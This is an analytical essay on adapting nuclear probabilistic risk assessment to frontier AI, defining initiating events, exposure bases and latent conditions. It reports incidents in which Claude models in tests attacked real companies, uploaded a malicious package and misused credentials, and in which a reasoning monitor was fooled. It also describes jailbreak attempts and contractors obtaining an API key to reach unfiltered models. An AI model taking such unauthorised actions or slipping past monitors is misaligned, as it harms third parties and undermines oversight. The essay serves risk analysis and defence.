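# Initiating events, system boundaries and end states for frontier AI risk models

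## How nuclear risk models use initiating events, boundaries and end states

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for listing the ways an accident could happen in a technical system and estimating how often each would occur and how bad it would be. It is best known for its use on nuclear power reactors, and outside the United States it is usually called probabilistic safety assessment. A reactor PRA traces each accident from a defined trigger, the initiating event, to a defined outcome, the end state, which in many reactor studies is damage to the core. Analysts also fix the system boundary beforehand, which defines what counts as part of the plant. Some researchers want similar estimates for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, covering both misuse and loss of control. Whether that is possible depends on how well these nuclear concepts apply to AI, and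 their nuclear meanings are more specific than the everyday words suggest.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

The usual starting point is a definition by two American risk analysts. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answers fill a table. Each row holds a scenario *s*, its likelihood *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole table:

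R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Each row is a category of events, so "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes that cause slightly different damage. The categories must not overlap, or the same event will be counted twice in the sum.

Kaplan and Garrick treat risk as a curve rather than using the common shorthand of probability times consequence, because a single number loses too much information. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths and the certainty of one death both give one expected death, but few people would call them the same risk. To build the curve, they sort the rows by severity and add up the likelihoods, starting from the worst row. The curve then shows, for any level of damage, the chance of damage at least that bad.

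They also distinguished frequency from probability, which people often use interchangeably. They defined a frequency as the result of repeated trials, which can be imaginary, such as running a plant for a million years and counting how often an event occurs. They defined a probability as a degree of belief, so an analyst can be 90% confident that a frequency lies below some value. In their fuller definition of risk, they replaced each single likelihood with a probability distribution over the possible frequencies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s 2013 *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* makes a simpler distinction, in which a frequency is an expected number of occurrences per unit of time and a probability has no unit.

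### Event trees and fault trees

Most of the methods for filling in the table go back to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400). According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide *Defining initiating events for purposes of probabilistic safety assessment* (1993), the study introduced the concept of initiating events together with the event tree method. For pressurised-water reactors, it used 23 categories of transients (disturbances such as a turbine trip) and six categories related to loss of coolant. Its results included curves of frequency against number of deaths. Critics soon objected that no finite list of scenarios could be complete.

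An event tree runs forward in time. In the NRC's example of a parachutist, the initiating event is the jump from the aeroplane. The main chute opens or it doesn't, and if it doesn't, the reserve chute opens or it doesn't. Each fork is a branch point, and the NRC calls the heading over it a "top event". The tree has three ends: a landing under the main chute, a landing under the reserve, and a death. Each path from the jump to an end is an accident sequence.

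Analysts use a fault tree to estimate the probability that the reserve chute fails. The tree starts with the failure and works back through possible causes, such as a tangled chute, a broken rip cord or a dead battery in the automatic release. Analysts stop when they reach failures for which they have data, called basic events. The event tree sets the order in which safeguards come into play, and a fault tree at each branch point shows how that safeguard could fail.

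Another of the NRC's examples shows the logic. One pump system fails if any of pumps A, B or C fails. A second system fails if D or E fails. The plant loses pumping only when both systems are down:

(A or B or C) and (D or E)

The smallest combinations of failures that cause the loss, called minimal cutsets, are six pairs: AD, AE, BD, BE, CD and CE. Suppose, for illustration, that each pump fails independently on one demand in a hundred. Each pair then has a probability of one in ten thousand. Adding the six pairs gives a loss probability of roughly six in ten thousand, which the analyst writes at the branch point.

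Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Bad fuel oil can stop every diesel generator on a site at once, so multiplying the generators' separate failure probabilities would underestimate the chance of losing them all. PRAs therefore include such common-cause failures as separate entries.

### What makes an event an initiating event

The NRC defines an initiating event as one that disturbs a plant's steady operation, might leave it in an undesired condition, and requires successful mitigation. The NRC also quotes the PRA standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society (ASME/ANS), in which an initiating event challenges control and safety systems whose failure could lead to core damage or a release of radioactive material. The IAEA definition is similar. All three describe a departure from normal operation after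 which the outcome depends on safeguards. The event need not be a malfunction. A parachutist's jump, for example, is an initiating event even though nothing has gone wrong, because survival then depends on the parachute.

An initiating event is also distinct from the hazard that causes it. In the NRC's example, earthquakes in general are a hazard, and shaking of a particular strength, say 0.3g (three-tenths of the acceleration of gravity), is a hazard event. The initiating event is the shaking's effect on the plant. For a weak 0.1g earthquake, this is typically a manual shutdown. At 0.3g or 0.5g, analysts typically assume that the plant loses power from the grid.

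Whether an event is an initiating event depends on its place in the accident sequence, not on its physical nature. If a steam generator tube bursts at random while the plant is running, PRA analysts treat the burst as an initiating event and estimate its frequency. If the heat and pressure of an accident already under way burst the same tube, they model the burst as a later step and estimate its probability given the earlier steps, even though the hole in the tube may be identical.

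Analysts cannot draw an event tree for every possible initiating event, so they group events that require the same response. A failed main steam isolation valve and a failed feedwater pump generally both go into a "loss of feedwater" group. The Reactor Safety Study grouped pipe breaks by diameter (half an inch to two inches, two to six inches, and six inches or more) because the size of the break determines which safety systems have to work and how quickly.

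Many initiating events are ordinary. The IAEA cites a compilation by the contractor EG&G of 3,574 transients over 423 plant-years at pressurised-water reactors, or about 8.4 per plant per year. An initiating-event frequency can exceed one, as it does here, because it is a rate rather than a probability.

Analysts express the frequency of initiating events per unit of exposure, here the plant-year. This unit is called the exposure basis, and a frequency has no meaning without one. The choice of which years to count greatly affects the result. An early American compilation, from 1978, counted from in-service dates supplied by the utilities. Its successor counted from the first day of commercial operation, which removed 137 events from the data. Leaving out each plant's first year of operation lowered the frequencies by about a fifth. For present-day American plants, analysts count events using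 the event reports that licensed operators file, as set out in Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Events Coding Guidance*.

### Where the plant ends, and what state it is in

The NRC routinely uses the plant boundary to sort causes into internal and external hazards, though its glossary has no entry for the term. Internal hazards are equipment failures, human errors, and fires and floods that begin on site, while earthquakes, high winds and floods from elsewhere are external. Analysts once drew the boundary around individual pieces of equipment, so a fire inside the plant counted as an external event.

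Nuclear risk models class loss of offsite power as an internal event "by historical convention", even though the grid is outside the plant. The exception is a loss caused by an external hazard such as an earthquake. This treatment shows how a boundary works in practice. The model represents the diesel generators in detail, down to the fuel oil, but reduces the grid to a single number, its failure frequency, so modellers do not have to explain why it fails.

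A full-scope PRA generally considers only the reactor and its associated systems. Analysts include spent fuel pools, where used fuel cools, only when they widen the study to the site. The IAEA's *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024) has separate chapters for these pools and for sites with several reactors. The NRC's definition of human error excludes malevolent behaviour, so analysts do not model sabotage as human error. The boundary also limits the model to one particular plant as it is currently built and run, so analysts have to update the model when the owners change the equipment or procedures.

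The NRC scheme uses plant operating states to distinguish the conditions a plant can be in when an initiating event occurs. Analysts usually describe each state by factors such as the heat still coming off the fuel, the water level, the temperature, and the means of removing heat. Operation at power is one state, and its lower limit is typically between 15 and 25% of full power. Below that limit, operators may have blocked safety systems that would otherwise start automatically, so the same initiating event can unfold quite differently. A frequency calculated for power operation therefore does not cover a refuelling outage.

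A single generator out for repair does not normally change the operating state. Analysts account for it as unavailability, the probability that the generator cannot do its job when needed. A generator that was out for repair 17.5 hours a year and otherwise always worked would have an unavailability of 0.002. A generator out for repair is an example of a latent condition, a standing weakness that does not itself start an accident and may go unnoticed until an initiating event occurs.

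### End states, and one sequence with numbers

The NRC defines an end state as a group of conditions "selected to characterize the plant states" at the end of an accident sequence. The analyst chooses the point at which to stop and assess the consequences, because an accident's effects can continue for decades.

For the best-known reactor metric, that point is the onset of core damage. Under the ASME/ANS definition, the core is no longer covered by water and has heated up so far that severe fuel damage is expected, in enough of the core to affect public health if the material escaped. This point comes before a meltdown, as core damage can occur without any fuel melting. To calculate the onset, engineers often use a temperature limit, such as 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 Celsius) for the metal cladding around the fuel.

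The figures in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a plant loses its grid connection, an event called loss of offsite power, 0.03 times per reactor-year. When this happens, all the backup generators fail with probability 0.002. If they all fail, operators fail to restore power in time with probability 0.1.

| Path after loss of offsite power | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year | End state |
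|---|---|---|---|
| Generators work | 0.03 × 0.998 | 0.02994 | Safe |
| Generators fail, power returns in time | 0.03 × 0.002 × 0.9 | 0.000054 | Safe |
| Generators fail, power does not return in time | 0.03 × 0.002 × 0.1 | 0.000006 | Core damage |

The last row is six core damage events per million reactor-years. The three rows add up to 0.03 because every loss of power ends in one of them.

The 0.03 is a frequency and the only number with a unit. The other two are conditional probabilities, each assuming that everything to its left has already happened. Multiplying a frequency by any number of probabilities gives another frequency. If an analyst used the number of generator failures per year instead of a conditional probability, the product would be in events per year squared, which is not a valid unit for a frequency.

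The conditions matter as much as the units, because the 0.1 probability of failing to restore grid power applies only to one kind of power loss at one kind of plant. In an earthquake PRA, the NRC notes, analysts assume a loss of offsite power and remove grid recovery from the event tree. In the example, this changes the 0.1 to 1 and raises the chance of core damage given the loss of power from 0.0002 to 0.002, before accounting for any earthquake damage to the generators.

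The rate of 0.03 per year is also uncertain. A plant would have about a 55% chance of going twenty years without losing the grid if its true rate were 0.03, and about an 82% chance if it were 0.01, so a clean record at one plant barely distinguishes the two rates. Kaplan and Garrick therefore start with an estimate based on general engineering knowledge and the experience of similar plants, and then use Bayes' theorem to update it with the plant's own history.

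Core damage frequency for the whole plant is the sum over all the sequences that end in core damage:

Core damage frequency = Σ (frequency of initiating event i) × (probability of core damage, given i)

If the formula omits an initiator, the total is too low by exactly that initiator's term, as the IAEA points out. An analyst who left out loss of grid power would understate this plant's core damage frequency by six in a million per reactor-year, and nothing in the remaining arithmetic would reveal the omission.

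### From core damage to public harm

Reactor PRAs are divided into three levels by how far they follow an accident. Level 1 ends at core damage. Many uses of PRA stop there and take core damage as a surrogate end state, which stands in for the final harm because it is easier to define and estimate.

Level 2 starts from the core damage sequences and assesses whether radioactive material gets out. That depends mainly on the containment, the steel or concrete structure around the reactor, which may hold, fail early or late, or let material past through a connected pipe. Analysts often put a "bridge" event tree between the levels, because some equipment, especially containment systems, has no effect on whether the core is damaged but a large effect on what follows. If one core damage event in ten led to a large early release (again an invented figure), the power-loss sequence would contribute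 0.6 such releases per million reactor-years.

Level 3 models the effects of the release on the surrounding area. It uses the weather, the number of people living nearby and how fast they can leave to estimate early deaths, later cancers and sometimes contaminated land and economic loss. The same release can do very different damage depending on the wind, so the result is naturally a curve of the kind Kaplan and Garrick described.

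End states also get harder to define further from the reactor core. Core damage is defined by a temperature limit, but "large release" had no approved definition when the NRC published its glossary. The agency's staff had considered several, including a release that causes at least one early death and a release of a specified fraction of the core's radioactive inventory. A definition based on deaths makes the end state depend on the nearby population as well as the reactor, so a release that counts as large beside a city might not count as large in a desert.

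### Why the question arises for AI

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to modelling the systemic risks of their most capable models, roughly the risks of large-scale harm to society. The code does not specify a method. Nuclear PRA is an obvious candidate because it already quantifies the risk of rare accidents in a form that a regulator can inspect. But a reactor has a steady state that can be disturbed, a site boundary, and a core whose temperature an engineer can calculate. Nobody has agreed on equivalents for a general-purpose AI model. People use it for purposes the developer never chose, and much of the harm would occur on other people's computers or in laboratories the developer will never see.

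## What can count as an initiating event for a general-purpose model

The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a non-profit project, has adapted PRA into a method it calls PRA for AI. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, a page on the method, gives four examples of initiating events: a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) followed by hostile use, fine-tuning that changes the model's behaviour, a mistake or hallucination of important information, and a sudden jump in capabilities. The page mentions these in passing, so it would be unfair to treat them as a finished list. An analyst would have difficulty putting a yearly frequency on any of the four, for different reasons.

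### Four tests

The nuclear definitions, and the way analysts use them, give four tests for an initiating event:

1. It is a discrete occurrence, so an observer with full records could write down when it happened.
2. Analysts can count it on a stated exposure basis, such as a plant-year.
3. It calls on safeguards: from that moment, the outcome depends on whether some protection works.
4. Analysts can group it with other events that need the same response.

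Reactor analysts identify initiating events largely by a physical marker, the reactor trip, which is a rapid shutdown that happens while the reactor is producing heat. Idaho National Laboratory counts an event in its initiating-event categories only if it goes with a trip. NRC staff use much the same test when they analyse real incidents. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) defines an initiating event as an incident that requires a trip, and a degraded condition as a loss of function that does not require one. Even a loss of offsite power goes into a separate category if the reactor keeps running.

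The closest equivalents to a reactor trip in an AI model are a refusal by the model and a block by a classifier, a separate program that screens prompts or outputs for dangerous content. Both are a poor basis for counting initiating events because they include only the attempts that a safeguard detected. If the classifier is off, it records no blocks, however many attempts people make. An analyst therefore has to define the initiating event independently of the safeguards and then look for it in the transcripts, the full records of users' requests and the model's actions.

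### Hazards, latent conditions and branch points

Suppose a criminal group wants to use a model to break into a hospital's network. The group is a hazard even if it does nothing this year. Its first request to the model for help with the attack is the initiating event. Whether the model refuses and whether a classifier blocks the answer are branch points. If an engineer accidentally switched the classifier off a month earlier, that is a latent condition. It has no effect until a request arrives, when the classifier is certain to fail to block the answer.

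The distinction between a hazard event and an initiating event matters more for AI misuse than for most equipment failures. For internal events, the PRA standard text that GlobalSpec carries treats the two terms as synonyms. Human attackers are more like earthquakes, for which the terms differ. The group's decision to attack the hospital is a hazard event, and it becomes an initiating event only when a request reaches the AI model. Many such decisions never become initiating events because the attackers use other tools.

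### The candidates

The table adds four more candidates to the PRA for AI examples.

| Candidate | Discrete and countable? | Calls on safeguards? | Place in the risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak followed by hostile use | Yes | The attempt does; the jailbreak is a safeguard failing | Branch point |
| Fine-tuning that changes behaviour | Yes | Only if someone screens the training job | Usually a latent condition |
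| Mistake or hallucination | Yes, in huge numbers | Only if someone relies on the output | Depends on the use |
| Sudden capability jump | Poorly | No | A change to the system itself |
| Attack attempt by a person | Yes, once "attempt" has a definition | Yes | Initiating event |
| Harmful action begun by the model | Yes | Yes | Initiating event |
| Theft of model weights | Yes | The attempt does | End of one tree, start of another |
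| Release | Yes | Not by itself | Start of exposure |

A successful jailbreak happens after someone has begun an attempt and the model's refusals have failed to stop it. An analyst can still start the event tree there, but must then leave out the refusal branch. In a hypothetical case, a model faces 1,000 hostile attempts a year, its refusals fail in 2% of them, and a classifier misses 5% of those that get through, so one attempt a year gets past both safeguards. Starting from the 20 jailbreaks a year and multiplying by 5% gives the same answer. But an analyst who took the 20 jailbreaks from incident reports and multiplied by both 2% and 5% would get 0.02 a year, or one in fifty years.

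A jailbreak technique that someone posts online needs separate treatment. The posting happens on a particular date, but the technique then works for anyone who copies it until the developer fixes the weakness. During that period, it is a latent condition in the model's refusals.

An attack attempt by a person passes all four tests if the analyst defines what counts as one attempt. An attacker might send 400 prompts over three weeks from several accounts. If the model complies with 1% of such prompts and the prompts are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one works. Real prompts are not independent, since attackers learn from each refusal, but the example shows why an analyst cannot use a failure rate from single-prompt tests in a tree that counts whole attempts.

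In its September report on misuse of its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) tracks hostile actors under its own label, "Generative Threat Groups". This suggests that it would be workable to count one actor's pursuit of one goal as one attempt, however many prompts it takes. The report's cases can't show how often such attempts occur, though, because Anthropic can describe only the actors it found.

The model can also start the sequence itself. In that case, the analyst should define the initiating event as the model's first action beyond what its instructions permit, and leave the model's dispositions out of the definition. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's August 2026 definition of misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation", which need not be observable. A latent property can't serve as an initiating event because it doesn't occur at a particular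 time or require a safeguard to respond. The analyst can group the model's actions by the response they require. An attack on an outside computer requires network isolation and a monitor that can block it in time, while deliberately poor work on a research task requires someone to check the results.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, is easy to date and count, but it usually fails the third test. If a company fine-tunes a model on its customer emails and unknowingly weakens the model's refusals, no safeguard has to respond at the time. Similarly, if a maintenance crew at a nuclear plant fails to restore a system after working on it, the NRC treats the error as a reason the system may be unavailable when it is later needed. Fine-tuning becomes an initiating event when a provider screens training jobs and a user submits one designed to remove the refusals, because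 the screening then has to work.

A model's mistakes are easy to count but very hard to group. The same kind of model error may produce a wrong release date for a film and a wrong dose of a drug, but only the dose needs a pharmacist to catch it. A more useful initiating event is an error that someone is about to act on, and analysts can group these events by the check that could catch the error first. In a misuse sequence, a mistake is a branch point and may even end the sequence safely, for example if an attacker follows a hallucinated recipe that produces nothing.

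A capability jump is a difference between models rather than an event within one, and developers usually find it by comparing one model with the next. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote that an unreleased internal model showed no jump as large as the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. A jump can change many numbers in the tree at once, such as how many people attempt an attack and how often a classifier stops them. Reactor analysts update the whole PRA when the owners alter the plant, and updating the whole risk model also suits a capability jump.

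Theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of it, can end one analysis and start the next, as core damage does in nuclear risk analysis. In the first analysis, an attempted theft is the initiating event, the developer's security is the safeguard, and a completed theft is the bad end state. The completed theft can then start a misuse tree with far fewer safeguards, because the thief can run the copy without the developer's classifiers or account bans.

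The remaining candidate, release, works better as the start of exposure than as an initiating event, like the first day of commercial operation in the reactor data. The parachutist's jump is a possible precedent for counting release as an initiating event, since both are planned acts after which everything depends on safeguards. But a jump makes at most one demand on each chute, while a release opens months of use with thousands of separate demands. If a tree started at release, its initiating frequency would be undisputed, but a single conditional probability would then contain everything the analyst wanted to find out. Publishing the weights for anyone to download is the kind of release most like the jump, because the developer cannot take it back.

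Even the candidates that qualify are harder to treat as initiating events than a pipe break is, because attackers adapt to the safeguards and some harms build up gradually, with no starting moment to count.

### Choosing the exposure basis

Reactor analysts can use the plant-year because a plant does roughly the same thing from one year to the next. A model's use can grow tenfold in a year, and its developer may replace it within months. In an invented example, a developer's model answers one billion queries in the first year, stays in service for all twelve months, and faces 200 hostile actors who make five attempts each. In the second year, queries rise to ten billion and hostile actors to 400, still with five attempts each, and the developer replaces the model every four months.

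| Exposure basis | Attempts, first year | Attempts, second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per million queries | 1 | 0.2 | Five times lower |
| Per actor-year | 5 | 5 | None |
| Per model-year | 1,000 | 2,000 | Twice as high |
| Per deployment | 1,000 | 667 | A third lower |

Depending on the denominator, a developer could truthfully report that attacks had fallen by 80%, stayed the same, doubled or fallen by a third. The public faces twice as many attempts in the second year, and only the model-year figure shows this increase directly. The other figures are usable if the developer also publishes the number of queries, actors or deployments in the period, so that readers can multiply by it.

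A good basis is one where doubling the exposure would roughly double the events. Queries should meet this test for hallucinations but not for attacks, because a million new users asking for recipes add almost no attackers. The actor-year is closer to the cause of attacks, but the number of hostile actors is the hardest of these quantities to observe. For actions that a model begins itself, the natural basis is the agent run (one session in which the model works on a task with tools) or an hour of such work. Analysts can count thefts of model weights per developer-year.

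Model-years from different models may also not be comparable. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard failure-rate calculations are insufficient for modern AI. A neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates, and fine-tuning and new releases keep changing the system. The paper calls the result "a time-varying failure surface" and asks assessors to estimate likelihoods in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude. If this is right, the average over ten model-years from ten different models may fit none of them. Coarse bands would absorb most of the differences in the table above, but they would not correct the error from using the wrong denominator, as two Anthropic reports on the same incidents show.

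### The 2026 cybersecurity tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and published a longer alignment assessment. In every case the model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, which asks it to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt said that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misconfiguration in an environment that an outside partner had built. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that ship with released versions, which is standard for such tests.

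The incidents took different forms. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

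The misconfiguration was a latent condition, like a containment valve left open, rather than the event that started these sequences. Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated, but a necessary cause is not always an initiating event. The open connection was there before the runs began and did nothing on its own. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about it until July.

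The test run has a better claim. It is discrete and countable, and it asks a model without its usual safeguards to attack something, so its safety depends on the isolation. A tree that starts there looks like this:

Break-ins per year = (test runs per year) × P(internet open) × P(model attacks a real system, given open internet) × P(attack succeeds, given that it begins)

This version is useful to whoever runs the tests because it shows what better isolation would achieve. Its weakness is that test runs are the normal operation of a test programme. It also fails to cover a related case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, but the testers had deliberately given it internet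 access, so no isolation had failed.

The model's first unauthorised action against a real system is the better initiating event for a risk model of the AI system as a whole, because it covers both cases and both require something to detect the action and stop it. The misconfiguration then helps to explain why the frequency was as high as it was. An analyst can use either starting point, but cannot multiply the frequency of unauthorised actions by the probability that the internet was open, because the frequency already accounts for that probability.

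A single run can contain several candidates for the first action. Before Claude Mythos 5 published its package, it needed an email account, and signing up for one required a phone number that cost money. To get the money, it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency. It then found a free email provider and no longer needed to pay. One way to avoid counting each step as a separate event is to follow INL's coding, which separates an initial plant fault from the functional impacts that may accompany the same trip. The Mythos 5 run would then be one initiating event that begins with the first unauthorised step, with the upload and the database break-in coming later in the sequence. An analyst who started at the upload would miss runs in which a model tried something similar but gave up before that point.

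This definition also still worked when Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents. In July the company called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the models had treated the real internet as part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation. Researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that its surroundings were real, and it still took offensive actions unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. The list of actions changed only by the addition of the newly found incident, whereas a count of "alignment failures" would have gone from roughly none to four in two months.

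The frequency is much less stable. By July, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six that led to a break-in, or one in about 23,500. Counting incidents instead of runs gives one in 47,000, because four of the six runs hit the same company. In September it reported a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It found seven such runs in total, or one in about 69 million. The two rates differ by a factor of almost 3,000 even though they describe nearly the same events.

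Estimating how a model behaves when the internet is open requires the number of runs in which the connection was open and the model had reason to go looking, and neither denominator gives that number. Thezvi's commentary describes all 141,006 runs as having open access, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made. US Representative Casar's office wrote to Anthropic and listed the period, models and types of evaluation behind these runs among the questions the company had not fully answered.

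Anthropic's experiments come closer to providing the missing number. Anthropic built a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. These probabilities are conditional on the test setup, so they belong on a branch of the tree that starts from the test run. They provide little evidence of how often such a situation arises. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated.

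The later branches also depend on the initiating event. Anthropic checked whether its current safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it disclosed in July. The classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning presented the environment as simulated and the monitor accepted it. The faulty reasoning that led to the attack would also have made the monitor fail, so multiplying the attack frequency by the monitor's average miss rate would underestimate how often such attacks go undetected.

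One model, the internal research model, did end its attack by itself once it concluded that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript, it kept attacking in most of the reruns. The single observed stop is therefore weak evidence for a reliable branch in which the model stops itself.

### Eleven months without a classifier

The other 2026 case is easier to classify. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude models and give feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging of flagged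 messages.

This description includes a latent condition but no initiating event. The classifier was missing for a period of time, but its absence did not itself produce a request or start an attack. The initiating event would have been a contractor trying to get help with a weapon, and that was possible. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that someone with that aim could probably have been hired by one of its vendors.

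In the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, staff divide reports from operating plants into initiating events and degraded conditions. For an initiating event, they calculate the probability of core damage given that the event has happened. For a degraded condition, they calculate how much the probability of core damage rose while the equipment was out of service. An increase of one in a million or more makes the condition a "precursor", even if no accident began during that time.

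The same calculation for a missing classifier would be:

Added successes = (attempts per year) × (years without the classifier) × (success probability without it − success probability with it)

Suppose, as an invented example, that someone in the contractor pool makes a serious attempt once in ten years, and that the classifier would stop 95% of such attempts. If we ignore the model's own refusals, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.05 when the classifier is running and 1 when it is not. Eleven months without the classifier therefore adds 0.1 × 0.92 × 0.95, or about 0.09, expected successful attempts to get an answer. Turning an answer into a weapon would take many further steps, each with its own probability.

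Anthropic later used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to screen every human message from the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous answers. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful were potentially dual-use, meaning they could serve harmless or harmful ends. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

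That conclusion fits what the company found, but the review is mostly evidence of how many people tried, and much weaker evidence of what the missing classifier could have allowed. If the true rate of serious attempts were one a year, there would be about a 40% chance of seeing none in eleven months. Under the NRC's approach, a period without serious attempts does not cancel the added risk, because the calculation uses the expected rate of attempts. The 133 million exchanges add little reassurance because nearly all of them came from people doing their jobs, which is also why queries are a poor basis for estimating attacks.

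A second failure on the same platforms did involve a discrete event. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly, and used models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained that model's exposure within 90 minutes of learning of it. Obtaining the key passes all four tests. It happened at a particular time, analysts could count such breaches per contractor-year, the company had to detect and contain it, and other thefts of access would need the same response.

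So an initiating event had occurred while a safeguard was already missing. NRC analysts handle that combination with two calculations. First, they set the probability of the observed event to 1 and treat the degraded equipment as failed. Second, they calculate the risk added by the degraded condition alone, over the whole time it lasted. They record the larger result, because adding the two would count the overlap twice. For Anthropic's platforms, the first calculation would cover a few contractors who had already broken the rules, and the second would cover everyone who could have used the unfiltered models.

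## Triggers chosen by adversaries and harms with no trigger

Even if an attack attempt qualifies as an initiating event, its frequency may not be steady enough to use in a risk model. The objection has four steps:

1. Steel, welds and pressure determine how often a pipe breaks. The rate does not depend on what the analyst estimates or on the safeguards further along the sequence.
2. An attacker decides whether to act, when and by what route, and can study the defences first.
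3. A change in the defences, or a published estimate of where they are weakest, can therefore change how often people attack and how they do it.
4. A fixed frequency then describes the risk only under the defences that existed when someone estimated it, and it can mislead anyone who uses the model to choose between defences.

The third step is more accurate for some attackers than for others. Insurers can price burglary even though burglars choose their houses, because thousands of separate choices add up to a fairly steady rate. Small-scale fraud using AI models may behave the same way. The decisions of a dozen capable groups seeking a biological weapon would not produce such a steady rate.

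### How nuclear practice handles sabotage

US reactor analysts leave deliberate attacks out of the PRA. ASME's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) explicitly excludes deliberate human threats, such as sabotage and terrorism, and no other kind of hazard. Idaho National Laboratory quotes the NRC's original policy, which excluded sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material because there was "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk" for them.

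The NRC instead sets deterministic rules, which a plant either meets or fails, so nobody has to estimate how often attackers will strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) describes the main concern as radiological sabotage, a deliberate act against a plant that could endanger the public through exposure to radiation. Regulators specify a design-basis threat, which describes the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their weapons and any help from insiders.

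As a result, security assessments contribute little to frequency calculations. In one sabotage study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, contractors compared options by their effect on core melt frequency. They left out the results of design-basis threat assessments "because of their lack of frequency information".

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has occasionally quantified the risk from sabotage anyway. Its staff once estimated that designing plants to resist sabotage could avert 24,140 person-rem (a radiation dose summed over everyone exposed) at a cost of about $725 million. That ratio implied a low priority, but the staff assigned a medium one, partly because the risk was so uncertain. They eventually relied on existing physical-security rules.

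Sabotage analysts keep much of the rest of the PRA method. IAEA guidance on protecting nuclear facilities includes a step for identifying "initiating events of malicious origin", meaning deliberate acts that could start an accident. The analyst can then follow the accident through the plant's safety systems as usual, but without a frequency for the initiating event.

### The bioterrorism event tree

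The US Department of Homeland Security tried to estimate the frequency of deliberate attacks. In 2006 it completed a bioterrorism risk assessment based on reactor PRA. According to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), the model ranked 27 natural pathogens and one engineered strain of anthrax by risk.

The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* lists 17 stages in the model's event tree, starting with the rate at which terrorist groups begin attacks. Later stages cover the choice of target and pathogen, how the group acquires, produces and transports the pathogen, and whether the authorities intervene. The full tree could have about a billion paths. At 12 of the stages, the terrorists choose what happens next, and experts assigned a probability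 to each option, much as they would to a valve failing.

A National Research Council committee published a review of the model in 2008. Its main objection was that the probability of an adversary choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". For example, if scientists discovered that one pathogen was far more effective than they had thought, terrorists might well switch to it, but none of the probabilities in the tree would change.

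The committee also rejected the steady attack rate in the first stage. After a real attack, the government would change its defences, as it did after 11 September 2001, and analysts would have to re-estimate the tree's probabilities. The committee recommended deleting this stage and a later one for repeat attacks.

The repeat-attack stage also contained a mathematical error. If each further attack evades the authorities with probability q, the expected number of successful attacks, including the first, is 1/(1 − q), which is 10 when q = 0.9. The original formula gave 1.25, and a replacement that the committee received later gave 91. The correct formula also assumes an endless supply of equally promising attacks.

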